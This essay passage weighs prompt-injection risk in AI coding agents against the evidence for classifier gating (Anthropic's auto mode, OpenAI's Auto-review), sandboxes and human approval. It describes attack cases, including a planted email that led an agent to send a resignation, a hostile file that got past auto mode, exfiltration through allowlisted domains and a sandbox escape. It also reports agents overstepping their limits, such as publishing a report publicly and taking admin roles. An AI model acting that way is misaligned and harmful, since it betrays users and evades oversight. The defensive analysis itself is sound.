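In another respect, the analogy understates Rehberger's point. Every shuttle launch put stress on the seals, so each safe flight was at least weak evidence that they would hold. A coding session with no planted attack does not test the agent's defences. A million such sessions would provide almost no evidence about whether the agent can resist an attack, though they would suggest that attackers seldom try. Rehberger's argument is therefore a good reply to the claim that agents must be robust because nobody has broken them, but a poor one to the claim that the risk is low because few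 people are attacking.

Failed attacks are better evidence of security than sessions without incident. Fernando Irarrázaval invited the public to email an AI assistant running on Claude Opus 4.6 and trick it into revealing a secret, and none of about 6,000 attempts worked. The attempts weren't a random sample of future attacks, since the most capable attackers may not have taken part. If they had been, the result would support 95% confidence that fewer than about one in 2,000 future attacks would succeed. Willison acknowledges that training has made these attacks much harder, but says that the failures provide "no guarantees" against someone with a more sophisticated approach.

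Willison has also said he wants to see more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about auto mode, so he does not seem to be using that reply as an easy way to dismiss every favourable result.

### Statements from governments and OpenAI

The cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes countries (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US) released joint guidance on AI agents on 1 May 2026 (CISA, 2026). In *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026), the agencies tell organisations to use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks" and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. They want organisations to put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment" ahead of efficiency until security practices and standards mature. Taken literally, this advice would rule out running a coding agent on a laptop that holds credentials for a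 company's live systems.

The agencies also warn that small changes in wording can alter the results of existing evaluations, and that such gaps make it "nearly impossible" to validate an agent's security reliably. If they are right, developers have less reason to trust good test scores.

However, prompt injection is only one of many dangers in the guidance, which also covers excessive permissions, misunderstood goals, deceptive behaviour and decisions that nobody can trace. The agencies also recommend AI-based safeguards as part of a layered defence, including filters that look for prompt injection and a second agent that checks new tasks against policy. In August 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) repeated the advice about low-risk tasks after an agent removed another customer from a waiting list to get what its user wanted. This was an accident and involved no attacker, so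 some of the agencies' caution would remain even if prompt injection were solved.

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) contains the most quoted admission by a vendor, that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". The statement was about the agent in OpenAI's Atlas web browser, not its coding agent. OpenAI had trained a model to search for attacks, and it found strategies that human testers had missed. In one demonstration, the user asked for an out-of-office reply, but a planted email led the agent to send the user's resignation to the chief executive instead.

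OpenAI used such attacks to train a more resistant version of the agent and said it was optimistic that it could keep reducing the real-world risk. It compared prompt injection to online scams, which also persist despite efforts to stop them. Most people still use email despite scams, so a reader can fully accept OpenAI's admission and still consider the risk tolerable.

OpenAI's product decisions also support this case. *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (OpenAI, 2026) announced an optional setting for users with higher security needs, first for enterprise customers in February and then for personal accounts in June. According to OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*, the setting limits web browsing to stored copies of pages, turns off agent mode, and stops ChatGPT from downloading files. These limits are meant to keep an attacker from sending stolen data out, but planted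 instructions can still reach the model and distort its answers.

Willison welcomed Lockdown Mode because it removes one element of the trifecta using fixed rules rather than a model's judgment. He also inferred that ChatGPT's default settings don't robustly protect users against a determined attacker. OpenAI's security chief, Dane Stuckey, described Lockdown Mode as a worthwhile trade-off for people at elevated risk and "not meant for everyone". His description is consistent with Willison's inference, but it also reflects a view that most users don't face determined attackers.

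Lockdown Mode doesn't affect network access in Codex, so developers who use Codex depend on its own sandbox instead.

### Fixed limits outside the model

Willison and Rehberger both want a sandbox to limit what an agent can do, regardless of the model's output. A classifier's verdict can depend on how an attacker words a message, but no wording can open a network connection that the sandbox blocks. In a threat model, the sandbox moves the check from the context window to the boundary of the running program, where engineers have long experience enforcing limits.

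A sandbox also helps when a harmful action looks like ordinary work. Willison imagines a malicious package whose instructions tell the agent to run a second package before testing, and the second package steals data. Developers follow such setup instructions all the time, and he doubts any version of auto mode could recognise the danger. A sandbox with a restricted network could still stop the data from leaving.

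In August 2026 Rehberger reported an attack that he said defeated auto mode 80% of the time by getting the agent to run a hostile file. In a few runs the agent detected the compromise and tried to stop the malicious program, but auto mode blocked the attempt. A reader pointed out to Willison that the attack wasn't a classic prompt injection, because the model never followed planted instructions. A sandbox limits the damage from both kinds of attack.

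Willison prefers sandboxes on someone else's computer, such as the cloud versions of Claude Code and Codex. A hijacked agent there has no access to the developer's machine, although it could still leak the source code it is working on. He considers it easy to restrict an agent's file access but "really hard" to restrict its network access.

The main objection is that these limits make agents less useful. A coding agent may need to download packages, read documentation and log in to other services, and every exception gives an attacker another possible route. The Record reports that the NCSC mentioned one proposed fix that, its author conceded, would "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents".

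Willison feels this tension himself. He says that Claude Code without permission prompts feels like a completely different product, and he used it to finish three side projects in 48 hours. One took 40 minutes and three additional prompts. He removes the permission prompts but keeps the agent in a sandbox. This works well for experiments with public code and no secrets. It helps less when an engineer wants an agent to repair a live database, because the agent needs access to that database. For such cases, Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks* quotes the NCSC's advice that a system which can't tolerate the remaining risk "may not be a good use case for LLMs".

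Fixed rules also have flaws. Anthropic's Claude Cowork, an agent for general office work, could connect only to approved sites, but the security firm PromptArmor showed that an attacker could collect a victim's files through one of those sites, Anthropic's own service. In July 2026 Ayush Paul described how he had extracted a user's name, city and employer through a gap in the rules about which links Claude's chat product could open. Anthropic has closed that gap. PromptArmor also found that an agent from the data company Snowflake could escape its sandbox because its list of harmless commands allowed some harmful ones. Snowflake has fixed the flaw.

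These failures undermine one of Willison's arguments. He says AI-based detection is useless as a security defence because it isn't completely reliable, but by that standard many sandboxes would be useless too. A better argument is that when engineers find a gap in a fixed rule, they can usually close it and check that it stays closed, whereas a model trained to refuse one wording of an attack may still follow another.

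Someone has to review the agent's code before it leaves even a perfect sandbox, because a hijacked agent could have added a subtle flaw that the developer would then release to customers.

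## The case that current defences make the risk acceptable

Defenders of the current safeguards compare them with what developers would otherwise do. Few developers work inside a tight sandbox or study every command before approving it, and many approve by reflex or turn the checks off. A classifier that stops more dangerous actions than these developers do makes them safer, even though it sometimes fails.

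### How developers respond to permission prompts

Anthropic and OpenAI both argue that asking for permission too often makes people less safe. In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) report that some users of OpenAI's Codex respond to constant interruptions by switching to Full Access mode, which removes the sandbox. Others write standing rules that are far too broad, or approve commands they don't understand. Inside OpenAI, a sizable minority of users let every command beginning with "python" run outside the sandbox, which permits almost anything because Python is a general-purpose programming language.

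Claude Code users have similar habits. According to Anthropic, by June 2026, 5% of active command-line users allowed any shell command, and another 43% had rules for Python or a similar language that allow nearly as much. At some point, 62% of users had turned off all checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. According to The Decoder, new users approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users give the agent more autonomy. People who have used a tool for months may have good reason to trust it, so this trend need not mean they are careless.

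These habits and the 97% approval rate don't indicate how many of the approved commands were dangerous. Finding that out requires showing people commands known to be dangerous, as Anthropic later did.

### What auto mode checks

Anthropic published *How we built Claude Code auto mode* in March 2026, before auto mode became the default on August 14. The article gives four reasons an agent might do something dangerous. The agent may be overeager, trying to help but going further than the user would approve. It may make an honest mistake, such as taking a shared server for a test server. An attacker may have hijacked it through prompt injection. Or the model may be pursuing a goal of its own, which Anthropic said at the time it did not see in practice. Anthropic tuned auto mode's classifier on overeager behaviour and honest mistakes, but the classifier can block a dangerous action whatever the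 cause.

The classifier works in two stages. The first is a quick yes-or-no judgment that leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, the second stage reasons about the case before deciding. Anthropic tested the system on 10,000 actions from its employees' ordinary work. The first stage alone would have blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, but the two stages together blocked 0.4%. A low rate of false alarms matters for safety too, because people who were constantly interrupted would go back to skipping the checks.

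The classifier judges whether the user authorised each action, and an action doesn't qualify just because it relates to the user's goal. For example, a request to clean up old branches (separate lines of work on the same code) doesn't authorise the agent to delete them from a shared server. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, to lift a block, a user must name both the action and the detail that makes it dangerous. Users can also forbid actions, for instance by telling the agent not to upload its changes yet. But Claude Code doesn't save that instruction as a fixed rule, so it can be lost when Claude Code condenses a long conversation.

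By default, the classifier trusts the project folder and its connected online repositories, and treats everything else as external. It blocks actions such as downloading and running unknown code, sending out sensitive data, changing live systems and deleting cloud storage in bulk. Anthropic lists theft of code or secrets among the actions the classifier should never approve, even at the user's request.

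These rules can stop a hijacked agent even though the classifier doesn't receive the text that hijacked it. If a malicious file leads the agent to try to send passwords to an address the user never mentioned, that action alone is enough for the classifier to block it. An attacker therefore has to get past the probe that scans incoming text, redirect the agent, and make the resulting action look like something the user wanted.

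Anthropic describes three actions that auto mode blocked inside the company. In one, after an upload to an internal drive failed, Claude tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site. In another, Claude tried to shut down processes across about two thousand parts of a computing cluster and had queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs on hundreds of GPUs. In the last, someone asked for read-only access to billing data and Claude chose a role with full administrative control. The classifier stopped serious errors, but all three were accidents, so they are weak evidence about how well it would stop attacks.

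### The experiment with paid testers

For its comparison with human review, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. The testers knew they were being evaluated in a coding study, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. No dangerous command ran.

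The testers refused 143 of the commands (13.6%), whereas auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. The testers' decline is consistent with people tiring of reading prompts.

The two reviewers' mistakes also overlapped. Auto mode missed 116 commands, and the testers caught only six of those. Adding these testers as a second check would have raised the share of blocked commands from 89.0% to 89.6%.

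With more than a thousand testers, chance cannot explain a gap this large, but the setting might explain part of it. The testers worked in a test environment, with none of their own code or their employer's data at stake, and a developer working on a company's live database might read prompts more carefully. Still, real developers would have to catch more than six times as many dangerous commands as the testers did to match auto mode.

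The result also applies to typical reviewers, and some people are much more careful. Anthropic wrote in March that for someone who carefully checks every action, auto mode is "arguably a regression". The dangerous commands in the study were obvious, and a skilled attacker would try to make a command look routine. Anthropic commissioned the study and published it to support a product decision it was announcing, so an independent replication would be useful.

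### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also compared sessions in which people were doing their own work. It took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, using only accounts whose owners had agreed to let the company use their data. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 for the severity of any harm, and separately for how explicitly the user had asked for the harmful action. A severity of 7 meant harm about as serious as deleting rows from a live database.

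Among flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained harm of at least that severity that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of flagged auto mode sessions. Auto mode also had a lower rate at every other severity level Anthropic tested.

This evidence avoids the artificial setting of the experiment, but its percentages are shares of flagged sessions, so they depend on how readily the safety systems flag sessions in each mode. Suppose developers run 10,000 sessions in each mode, and six in each mode cause serious harm. If the safety systems flag 100 manual sessions and 250 auto mode sessions, including all the harmful ones, the shares would be 6% and 2.4%. Auto mode would look safer even though the two modes were equally safe.

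The two groups may also have been doing different work. Auto mode was optional at the time, and Anthropic advised users to review high-stakes changes themselves. If they followed that advice, the manual sessions would have included more work on live systems, where mistakes do more damage. Using a model as the grader is a smaller concern. Its errors would make the comparison less clear, but they would favour auto mode only if they differed between the two kinds of session.

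The flagged sessions therefore support the experiment but do not settle the question. They also include all kinds of unrequested harm, much of which may have been accidental, so developers can learn less from them about prompt injection than about the risk that an agent will delete something important.

### What the miss rate means

Willison points out that auto mode would still have allowed 11% of the dangerous commands in the experiment. That falls well short of the standard he applies to security filters.

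A defender can reply that auto mode allowed 11% of the dangerous commands, while the testers approved 86%, about eight times as many. For people who would otherwise run the agent with no checks, auto mode cuts the number of dangerous commands that get through to about a ninth.

This reply assumes that people give the agent the same work with or without auto mode. Auto mode makes it easier to leave an agent running for hours, and a longer run gives it more chances to attempt something dangerous. Dangerous attempts would have to increase about eightfold to cancel auto mode's advantage over the testers. That seems unlikely for a typical user, but someone who went from watching one agent to running several overnight might reach it.

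The miss rate also varies with the kind of action. In March, Anthropic reported that the classifier missed 17% of 52 overeager actions from real sessions. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had consented to. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) found a far higher miss rate on deliberately ambiguous tasks. It describes these tasks as a different workload and says the result does not contradict Anthropic's.

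Outside testing can lower the classifier's miss rate. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions and shared the successful ones with Anthropic. After Anthropic gave the classifier more context, such as whether a repository is public, its miss rate on Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Some of those attacks came from a set Anthropic had never seen, so memorising examples can't fully explain the improvement.

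OpenAI's results for Auto-review are similar. Trębacz and colleagues report that it refused 90.3% of synthetic overeager actions and 99.3% of synthetic prompt injection cases that involved running an attacker's code, stealing secrets or uploading data. The second figure fell to 90.2% when they added other categories, such as destructive deletions, though they judged most of the extra misses too minor to block. They warn that testers misled Auto-review and that it is not a guarantee of security.

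The classifier's average miss rate is a reasonable guide to how often it will miss an agent's accidental mistakes, because those mistakes aren't chosen to get past it. An attacker, however, can look for the kinds of action it tends to allow. The case for auto mode is therefore stronger against accidents than against attacks, and defence against attacks depends more on how well the model itself resists them.

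### Models trained to resist injection

The classifier matters only once the agent has attempted something dangerous. In a test that Anthropic commissioned, its latest models followed planted instructions 0.09% of the time without additional safeguards. With auto mode on, they never followed them in 720 attempts per model.

Two imperfect defences might be enough together if their failures are largely independent. Auto mode's design gives some reason to expect this, because the wording that fooled the agent never reaches the classifier. But the two would still tend to fail together if the agent mainly followed malicious requests that resembled ordinary work, since those are also the hardest for the classifier to recognise. People who consider the risk acceptable can add that sophisticated attacks on coding agents have been rare so far, which further lowers the risk to any one developer.

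### Weighing the risk against the benefits

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (May 2026) divides risk into likelihood and impact. Anthropic says that training and safeguards have steadily made failures less likely, while the possible damage has grown with the agents' abilities and access. Claude now routinely has enough access to take down one of Anthropic's internal services, which the company would have rejected a year earlier. But the benefits lost by not using agents have grown too, and Anthropic concludes that the balance "tips heavily toward adoption", as long as it can make the products safe.

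Vendors report clear benefits from coding agents. Users of auto mode on Anthropic's business plans complete about 25% more pull requests, and according to Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than under the old default. The vehicle company Nuro has agents do research overnight and present finished work for review in the morning. The Claude Code team relies on Claude Tag, an agent that works through the chat program Slack, to land 65% of its product engineering pull requests, according to *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team* (Willison, 2026).

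Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the reduction in interruptions with a sample of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. The sandbox allowed 9,280 of them, and each of the other 720 would have interrupted someone in manual mode. Auto-review approved 713 of those and refused seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the refusals, so people had to step in only three times.

These numbers probably overstate what a new user would gain. Companies that adopted auto mode early may already have been more productive, and a count of pull requests measures neither their size nor their quality. But even a much smaller gain could justify some risk. Suppose an agent saves a company $20,000 of a developer's time each year, and a successful attack would cost the company $1 million. On average, the company still saves money as long as the yearly chance of a successful attack is below 2%.

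The conclusion depends heavily on the size of the loss. If the developer's credentials also open customers' systems and an attack could do $100 million of damage, the chance would have to be below 0.02%. Customers, who didn't choose the agent and don't share in the time it saves, would also bear much of that loss. The cost-benefit argument is most convincing for a developer who risks mainly their own files.

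### The comparison with software packages

Developers already take a similar risk whenever they install a package, which is reusable code written by someone else. The code typically runs with the developer's own permissions and often brings in many further packages. Few developers read it all, and a malicious package could steal the same keys that a hijacked agent could. By default, Anthropic's auto mode follows this custom of trusting packages and lets the agent install those that the project's files already list. The argument goes that a developer who accepts packages from strangers can't reject a coding agent just because it isn't perfectly safe.

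That much is right, but the comparison doesn't show that the two risks are equally large. An agent is safer in that a model usually ignores planted instructions, while a malicious package's code runs. But packages are safer in that many people use the same version of a popular one, so when one user discovers that it is malicious, everyone else can remove it. An attacker can write a planted instruction for a single target, and nobody else may ever see it.

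The agent also adds to the existing risk from packages. In Willison's example, a package's documentation contains a setup instruction to fetch a second, malicious package, and the attack works because the agent follows such instructions.

### Reasons for skipping permissions altogether

Some developers turn off every check, which is riskier than using auto mode. In January 2026, before auto mode existed, a contributor to LessWrong, a forum where many readers worry about AI risk, criticised this habit in a post named after the Claude Code option *--dangerously-skip-permissions*. The contributor had noticed that even some people concerned with AI safety let agents run unrestricted, and replied to three reasons they might give.

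One argument for accepting the risk is that nothing catastrophic has happened yet. The author agrees that this is reasonable for current models but expects agents to become more dangerous. If agents change a little every two months, people who never revisit their habits may end up taking risks they would once have refused.

Another argument is that the benefits outweigh the risks. The author accepts that agents are very useful and will become more so, but distrusts this calculation because the benefits are concrete and the risks are invisible. The author would rather put a hard limit on the damage an agent can do and then be as productive as possible within it. To set that limit, someone still has to decide how much damage is tolerable. But the possible damage is easier to estimate than the chance of an attack, because a developer can list which files and accounts an agent can reach but can't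 look up how often attackers will try to hijack it.

The last reason comes from people who expect a sudden leap to an AI so capable that no precaution could contain it. They think today's agents are too weak to cause a catastrophe and that permission settings won't stop a dangerous one. The author replies that serious harm can come much earlier, as when an agent runs malicious code or steals sensitive information. The author compares this to asbestos, which people should still clear from their roofs even if a nuclear-armed state threatens their country.

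The post's author thinks that someone who let Claude run and test code unsupervised in January 2026 would "probably be fine", and does not call for people to stop using coding agents. One reader complained that Claude Code asks for a hundred permissions an hour and admitted to approving them without looking closely. The reader suggested a second agent to manage permissions, which is close to what Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* later announced. Others preferred to run the agent in a container without permission prompts.

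The author's most practical advice is to write down which risks one accepts. A developer might write that the agent may destroy anything in one backed-up project folder but must never be able to reach customers' data. Writing this down doesn't by itself make the agent safer, but it makes it harder to extend the agent's access without noticing. When Anthropic made routine a level of access it would have refused a year earlier, it may have been responding sensibly to better safeguards or growing used to the danger. A limit written down a year earlier would have given its staff something to check that decision against.

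## The assumptions on which the two sides part

Much of the argument over prompt injection depends on assumptions that people seldom write down. Someone who calls the risk "serious" is judging who attacks, what the agent can reach, how often attackers try and how much a loss would matter. Two people can disagree about whether the risk is serious without knowing which of these judgments they disagree on.

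### 640 assumptions about one system

In threat analysis, an assumption is a statement about a system that may or may not be true. According to *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants* (2022), analysts can use assumptions to justify including a threat and to prioritize safeguards. In *A descriptive study of assumptions in STRIDE security threat modeling*, Van Landuyt and Joosen (2021) collected 640 assumptions from 96 threat models of the same system. That system is a commercial service that produces invoices and payslips and delivers them by email, post or online banking.

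Master's students who already knew the system from a course wrote 91 of the models, and experienced practitioners wrote five. Everyone started from the same data-flow diagram. In a two-and-a-half-hour session, they listed threats on paper and their assumptions on a separate sheet. To save time, they left out two of STRIDE's six categories, denial of service and elevation of privilege. Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz classify indirect prompt injection as elevation of privilege.

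Most of the students' assumptions (59%) excluded threats. For example, "Encryption keys are stored safely" rules out every threat that begins with a stolen key. Another 24% explained why a threat was present, and 16% explained why a threat deserved more or less attention. The practitioners used a larger share of their assumptions to exclude threats (74%), but they wrote only 38, so the difference could be due to chance.

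Participants' assumptions varied widely even though they all saw the same diagram. About 40% of the assumptions were that some security measure, such as encrypted passwords, was in place. One participant assumed that the outside delivery companies were professional and properly secured, while another assumed that outside services meant no harm but still chose not to trust them. Only about 9% of the assumptions referred to the attacker, and fewer than half of those did so explicitly.

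In about 70% of cases, participants didn't say how an assumption affected the list of threats. A reader who sees "passwords are encrypted" has to guess which threats the writer dropped as a result. These participants had a sheet of paper for recording assumptions, whereas in ordinary practice, according to Van Landuyt and Joosen, people leave them implicit or at best note them informally. The study can't measure how many assumptions participants didn't write down, but 85% of the students said assumptions were difficult to specify.

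The researchers also judged 39 of the students' 602 assumptions clearly implausible, including a claim that payslips contain nothing very sensitive. A quarter of the students made at least one such assumption. Van Landuyt and Joosen therefore want analysts to record which threats each assumption excludes, so that they can reconsider those threats if the assumption turns out to be false. They also want analysts to describe the attacker explicitly.

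Writing assumptions down might not end an argument. The study did not test this, because its participants worked alone and never tried to reconcile their models. The replication experiment compared two ways of applying STRIDE but left out the ranking of threats by risk, the step that matters most in the dispute over coding agents. Aviv and colleagues compared the threats found with two methods, not the opinions of people who disagreed. A direct test would pair people who disagree about a system, have half the pairs write out their assumptions and the other half only talk, and see which pairs end up closer to agreement.

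### Six points of difference

Each main disagreement about coding agents concerns some part of a threat model. The positions below are typical, but few people hold every view in a column.

| Part of the threat model | People who call the risk serious tend to assume | People who call it acceptable tend to assume | Evidence that would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope: what counts as prompt injection | Hostile content that misleads the agent matters, with or without instructions in it | Resistance to planted instructions is the main measure | Incident reports that record the attacker's way in separately from the damage |
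| Attacker: whether they adapt | Attackers will revise an attack until it works | Most will reuse old attacks or get few tries | Tests by skilled people who can practise on the current version |
| Assets and boundaries: what the agent can reach | A hijacked agent can use everything on the developer's machine | The safeguards will hold it to the user's task | An inventory of files, keys and connections |
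| Likelihood: how often anyone tries | Attacks will come, so plan for them | Any one developer will rarely meet one | Counts of attempts, including failed ones |
| Baseline: what to compare with | A sandbox that keeps out the developer's keys | Users who approve by reflex or turn the checks off | A trial of all these arrangements on the same work |
| Risk tolerance: how much a rare, irreversible loss weighs | The worst case needs a firm limit | The average loss should be smaller than the benefit | Better estimates of the loss, though these can't settle the matter |

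### What counts as prompt injection

Willison defines prompt injection by its cause, which is joining trusted instructions and untrusted input into one text. He has long objected to looser uses of the term. Willison (2024) complained that people kept using it to mean jailbreaking, which is getting a model to break its own safety rules.

Other definitions differ. Learn Prompting's *Prompt Injection vs. Jailbreaking* describes prompt injection as overriding the developer's instructions with malicious or untrusted user input, which fits a chatbot better than an agent that reads a stranger's bug report. The definition in OWASP's 2026 list of risks for language-model applications is much broader. As the vendor Respan summarises it, prompt injection is input, from a user or elsewhere, that alters a model's behaviour in ways the developer did not intend. Read literally, that would include a document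 that confuses an agent by accident.

The definition of prompt injection mattered for Rehberger's August 2026 attack on auto mode, in which the agent ran a hostile file. In *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, Willison (2026) introduced the attack as a challenge to Anthropic's claims about prompt injection. Three days later, he accepted a reader's objection that it wasn't a classic prompt injection and called it a "confused environment attack", because the exploit came from the agent's working environment.

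A count of prompt injections should therefore exclude this attack, although the damage to a victim would be the same. The new label also affects which test results are relevant. A model that ignored every planted instruction would get a perfect score on a test of prompt injection but could still run the hostile file. So Anthropic's figures on planted instructions and Rehberger's 80% success rate against auto mode can both be correct.

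Other cases are just as hard to classify. Willison (2026) wrote in June that an incident in which a support bot allowed account takeovers hardly qualified as prompt injection, yet he tagged the post "prompt-injection", so a count of his posts under that tag would include it. Anthropic describes an internal exercise from February 2026 in which a researcher emailed an employee a ready-made prompt that looked like routine work. The employee ran it, and Claude sent out credentials in 24 of 25 repeats. Anthropic calls this direct prompt injection because the instructions came through the user, even though the user was the victim.

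A strict count of indirect prompt injections would exclude all three of these cases, although a broader count of attackers who turned an AI agent against the people it was supposed to serve would include them. Evidence can't show which definition is correct, but people who quote a count or a success rate can say which one they used.

### Whether the attacker adapts

Anthropic's strongest test results come from an outside evaluator, Trajectory Labs, whose attacks almost never worked on the newest Claude models. According to Anthropic, those attacks were optimised against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7. The results are therefore a fair test of defence against someone who reuses attacks that worked before, but they give less information about defence against someone who prepares an attack on the current version.

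Such preparation is easy to hide because anyone can buy Claude Code. An attacker can fail hundreds of times on their own machine and send out only the version that works. Defenders of auto mode can reasonably reply that a rehearsed attack may fail in a real project, because the classifier judges each action against what the particular user asked for. They can add that Anthropic can update the classifier when it learns of an attack, which limits how long the preparation stays useful.

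The number of attempts matters even if the attacker isn't clever. Anthropic reports that, on one benchmark, attacks on Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time in a single attempt and 5–6% of the time after 100 adaptive attempts. Repetition alone could explain that rise, since 100 independent attempts with a 0.1% chance each would succeed at least once about 9.5% of the time. The figures are therefore poor evidence that adapting helped, but they do suggest that a developer should consider how many attempts an attacker will get before relying on the single-attempt rate.

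### What the agent can reach

Anthropic has the classifier trust a project and its online repositories by default, but not a repository that someone connects during the session. Someone who relies on these rules will think of the agent as confined to one project. A critic will reply that the rules govern only what the classifier approves, and that if the classifier makes a mistake, the agent can still use every key on the machine.

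The two sides can also put the trust boundary in different places. Claude Code asks users whether they trust a folder before it starts work there. When a security company reported that a malicious change to a project could run code on a user's machine, Anthropic replied that the software was working as designed. Immersive Labs' *Claude Code RCE Vulnerability* quotes the reply, in which Anthropic places malicious changes to an already trusted repository "outside the threat model of the trust prompt". Anthropic did fix three flaws that let a project's code run before the user had answered that prompt.

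Anthropic therefore treats the same kind of hostile file as a vulnerability before the user answers the trust prompt and as expected behaviour afterwards. This position is coherent, and Anthropic points out that the code editor VS Code follows the same rule. But a developer who trusts a project on Monday and looks at a stranger's proposed change on Friday may not realise that Monday's answer covers both. Like most of the assumptions Van Landuyt and Joosen collected, Anthropic's statement excludes a threat. It concerns only the trust prompt, so another safeguard, such as a sandbox, could still stop the attack.

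An inventory would settle most of this disagreement for any one machine, if it listed both the network addresses the agent can reach and what the agent can do at each. Anthropic learned this from a case in which an attacker could move files out of Claude Cowork through an approved address. It now suggests treating each approval as a "capability grant" that gives the agent access to everything the service at that address can do.

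### How often anyone tries

Willison says a sandbox is the only safe way to run agents if there is "any risk of attracting the attention of an adversarial attack". On this view, the exact likelihood of an attack hardly matters once it is above zero. People who consider the risk acceptable do take the likelihood into account, and they think it is small.

How often agents encounter attacks can make a large difference. Suppose a company's developers run 100,000 agent sessions a year, and 5% of the attacks that an agent encounters succeed. If one session in 10,000 contains an attack, the company should expect a successful one about every two years. If one in a million does, it should expect one every 200 years. No laboratory result so far contradicts either rate.

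Threat-modeling methods usually fill this gap with an expert's opinion. *strideSEA* (2025), a method that combines STRIDE with attack trees, has analysts rate the likelihood of an attacker's actions as low, medium or high. Its designers acknowledge that the ratings may vary with the analyst's expertise but expect this to affect the results only slightly. That may hold when analysts roughly agree about how common an attack is, but it would not when their estimates differ by a factor of a hundred.

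Counts of known incidents help, but they miss attacks that nobody noticed. Anthropic warns that once hostile content has led an agent to send data out, the log shows only a successful, authorised request. Vendors could provide better data, because some already scan what their agents read for signs of an attack. If Anthropic published how often its scanner raises an alarm, and checked how many of those alarms were false, both sides would have a much narrower range to argue over. The figure would still omit attacks the scanner missed.

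### What auto mode is compared with

Cat Wu claimed that Anthropic had mitigated almost every attack. She also said, as Willison quotes her, that the risks from prompt injection and data theft were "far lower than the average human reviewer". The comparison with a human reviewer is a much more modest claim, and Anthropic's experiment with paid testers supports it for dangerous commands in general. Anthropic likewise wrote in March 2026 that whether its classifier's miss rate was acceptable "depends on what you're comparing against".

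Willison compares auto mode with a sandbox that never contains the developer's keys. He can still accept everything Anthropic says about human reviewers, because the two are advising on different decisions. A company choosing a default for all its customers has to consider what typical users will do, including those who will never configure a sandbox. An individual developer can choose the best setup they can maintain, even if few others use it.

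Sandboxes also reduce approval fatigue, the problem auto mode is meant to solve. Anthropic reports that its sandbox cut permission prompts by 84%, because the agent could work inside the boundary without asking. The company objects to relying on sandboxes because each new capability has to be configured, and a task that needs the network or the rest of the machine breaks the isolation. These are real drawbacks, and some developers won't use a sandbox because of them, but they are no reason to think auto mode protects developers as well as a sandbox would.

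A more informative experiment than the one with paid testers would give similar developers the same work under manual approval, auto mode, a sandbox, and auto mode inside a sandbox. The researchers would count the attacks that succeeded and the tasks developers finished. They would also need to check how many developers had turned their safeguard off after about a month.

The two sides already hold similar views on the value of fixed barriers. In an article that Willison called fantastic, Anthropic writes that protection in the model itself "will never be 100% effective, which is why it can't stand alone".

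### How much a rare, irreversible loss weighs

Both sides care whether a developer can undo the damage. When Anthropic graded harm in real sessions, it gave 0 to a fully reversible action, such as overwriting a scratch file, and 10 to irreversible company-wide harm, such as leaking all of a company's source code. But a scale like this only ranks harms, so it doesn't determine how many overwritten files are as bad as one leak, or how unlikely a leak must be before a developer may ignore the risk.

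Suppose an agent saves each developer 50 hours a year, but each developer's use of it carries a one-in-1,000 yearly chance of a leak that would take 20,000 hours to fix. The average loss is 20 hours per developer a year, so the agent is worth having on average. A company with 1,000 developers would expect about one leak a year and still save 30,000 hours overall. For a two-person firm, 20,000 hours is about five years of the firm's total work, and a leak would probably put it out of business.

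The large company and the small firm can reach opposite decisions because their circumstances differ. But the two partners in the small firm share their circumstances, and they could accept every number above and still disagree because their values differ. One might accept a small chance of losing the business in exchange for the time saved, while the other might refuse.

Both sides make exceptions to their general positions. Anthropic says agents are worth adopting on balance, but in April 2026 it judged Claude Mythos Preview too dangerous to release. Willison wants hard limits, but he accepts the risk that an agent in a cloud sandbox could leak the source code it is working on.

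### Telling facts from values

Whether attackers adapt, what an agent can reach and how often anyone attempts an attack are questions of fact, though some don't have good answers yet. The definition of prompt injection is a matter of convention. The choice of baseline involves both fact and judgment. How users respond to annoying permission prompts is a question of fact, but whether a vendor deserves credit for improving on users' bad habits, or blame for not making the safest arrangement the default, is a judgment about responsibility.

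We can find out whether two people disagree about likelihood by asking if they would change their minds were attacks much rarer or more common. A critic who would let an agent run outside a sandbox if only one session in a billion contained an attack disagrees with the other side about likelihood, while one who would still refuse has a different objection, which incident counts will not resolve. Willison clearly meant his prediction of a disaster in 2026 as a factual one, since he wrote in August that he would "dearly like to be proved wrong" by the end of the year.

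People can sometimes agree on what to do without agreeing on the facts. If an agent has no access to secrets or the network, it can't steal data for anyone, so its users don't need to agree on how often attackers try or how well they adapt. They would still have to review the code it writes. The factual disputes matter most for work that a sandbox would prevent, such as repairing a live database.

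Values are harder to set aside when the loss would fall on customers, who didn't choose the agent. A threat model can list their data among the assets and estimate the chance of a leak. But the people who run the company, and the customers if they are consulted, must judge how much the customers' interests should count against the developer's saved time.

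## How often attacks succeed in tests

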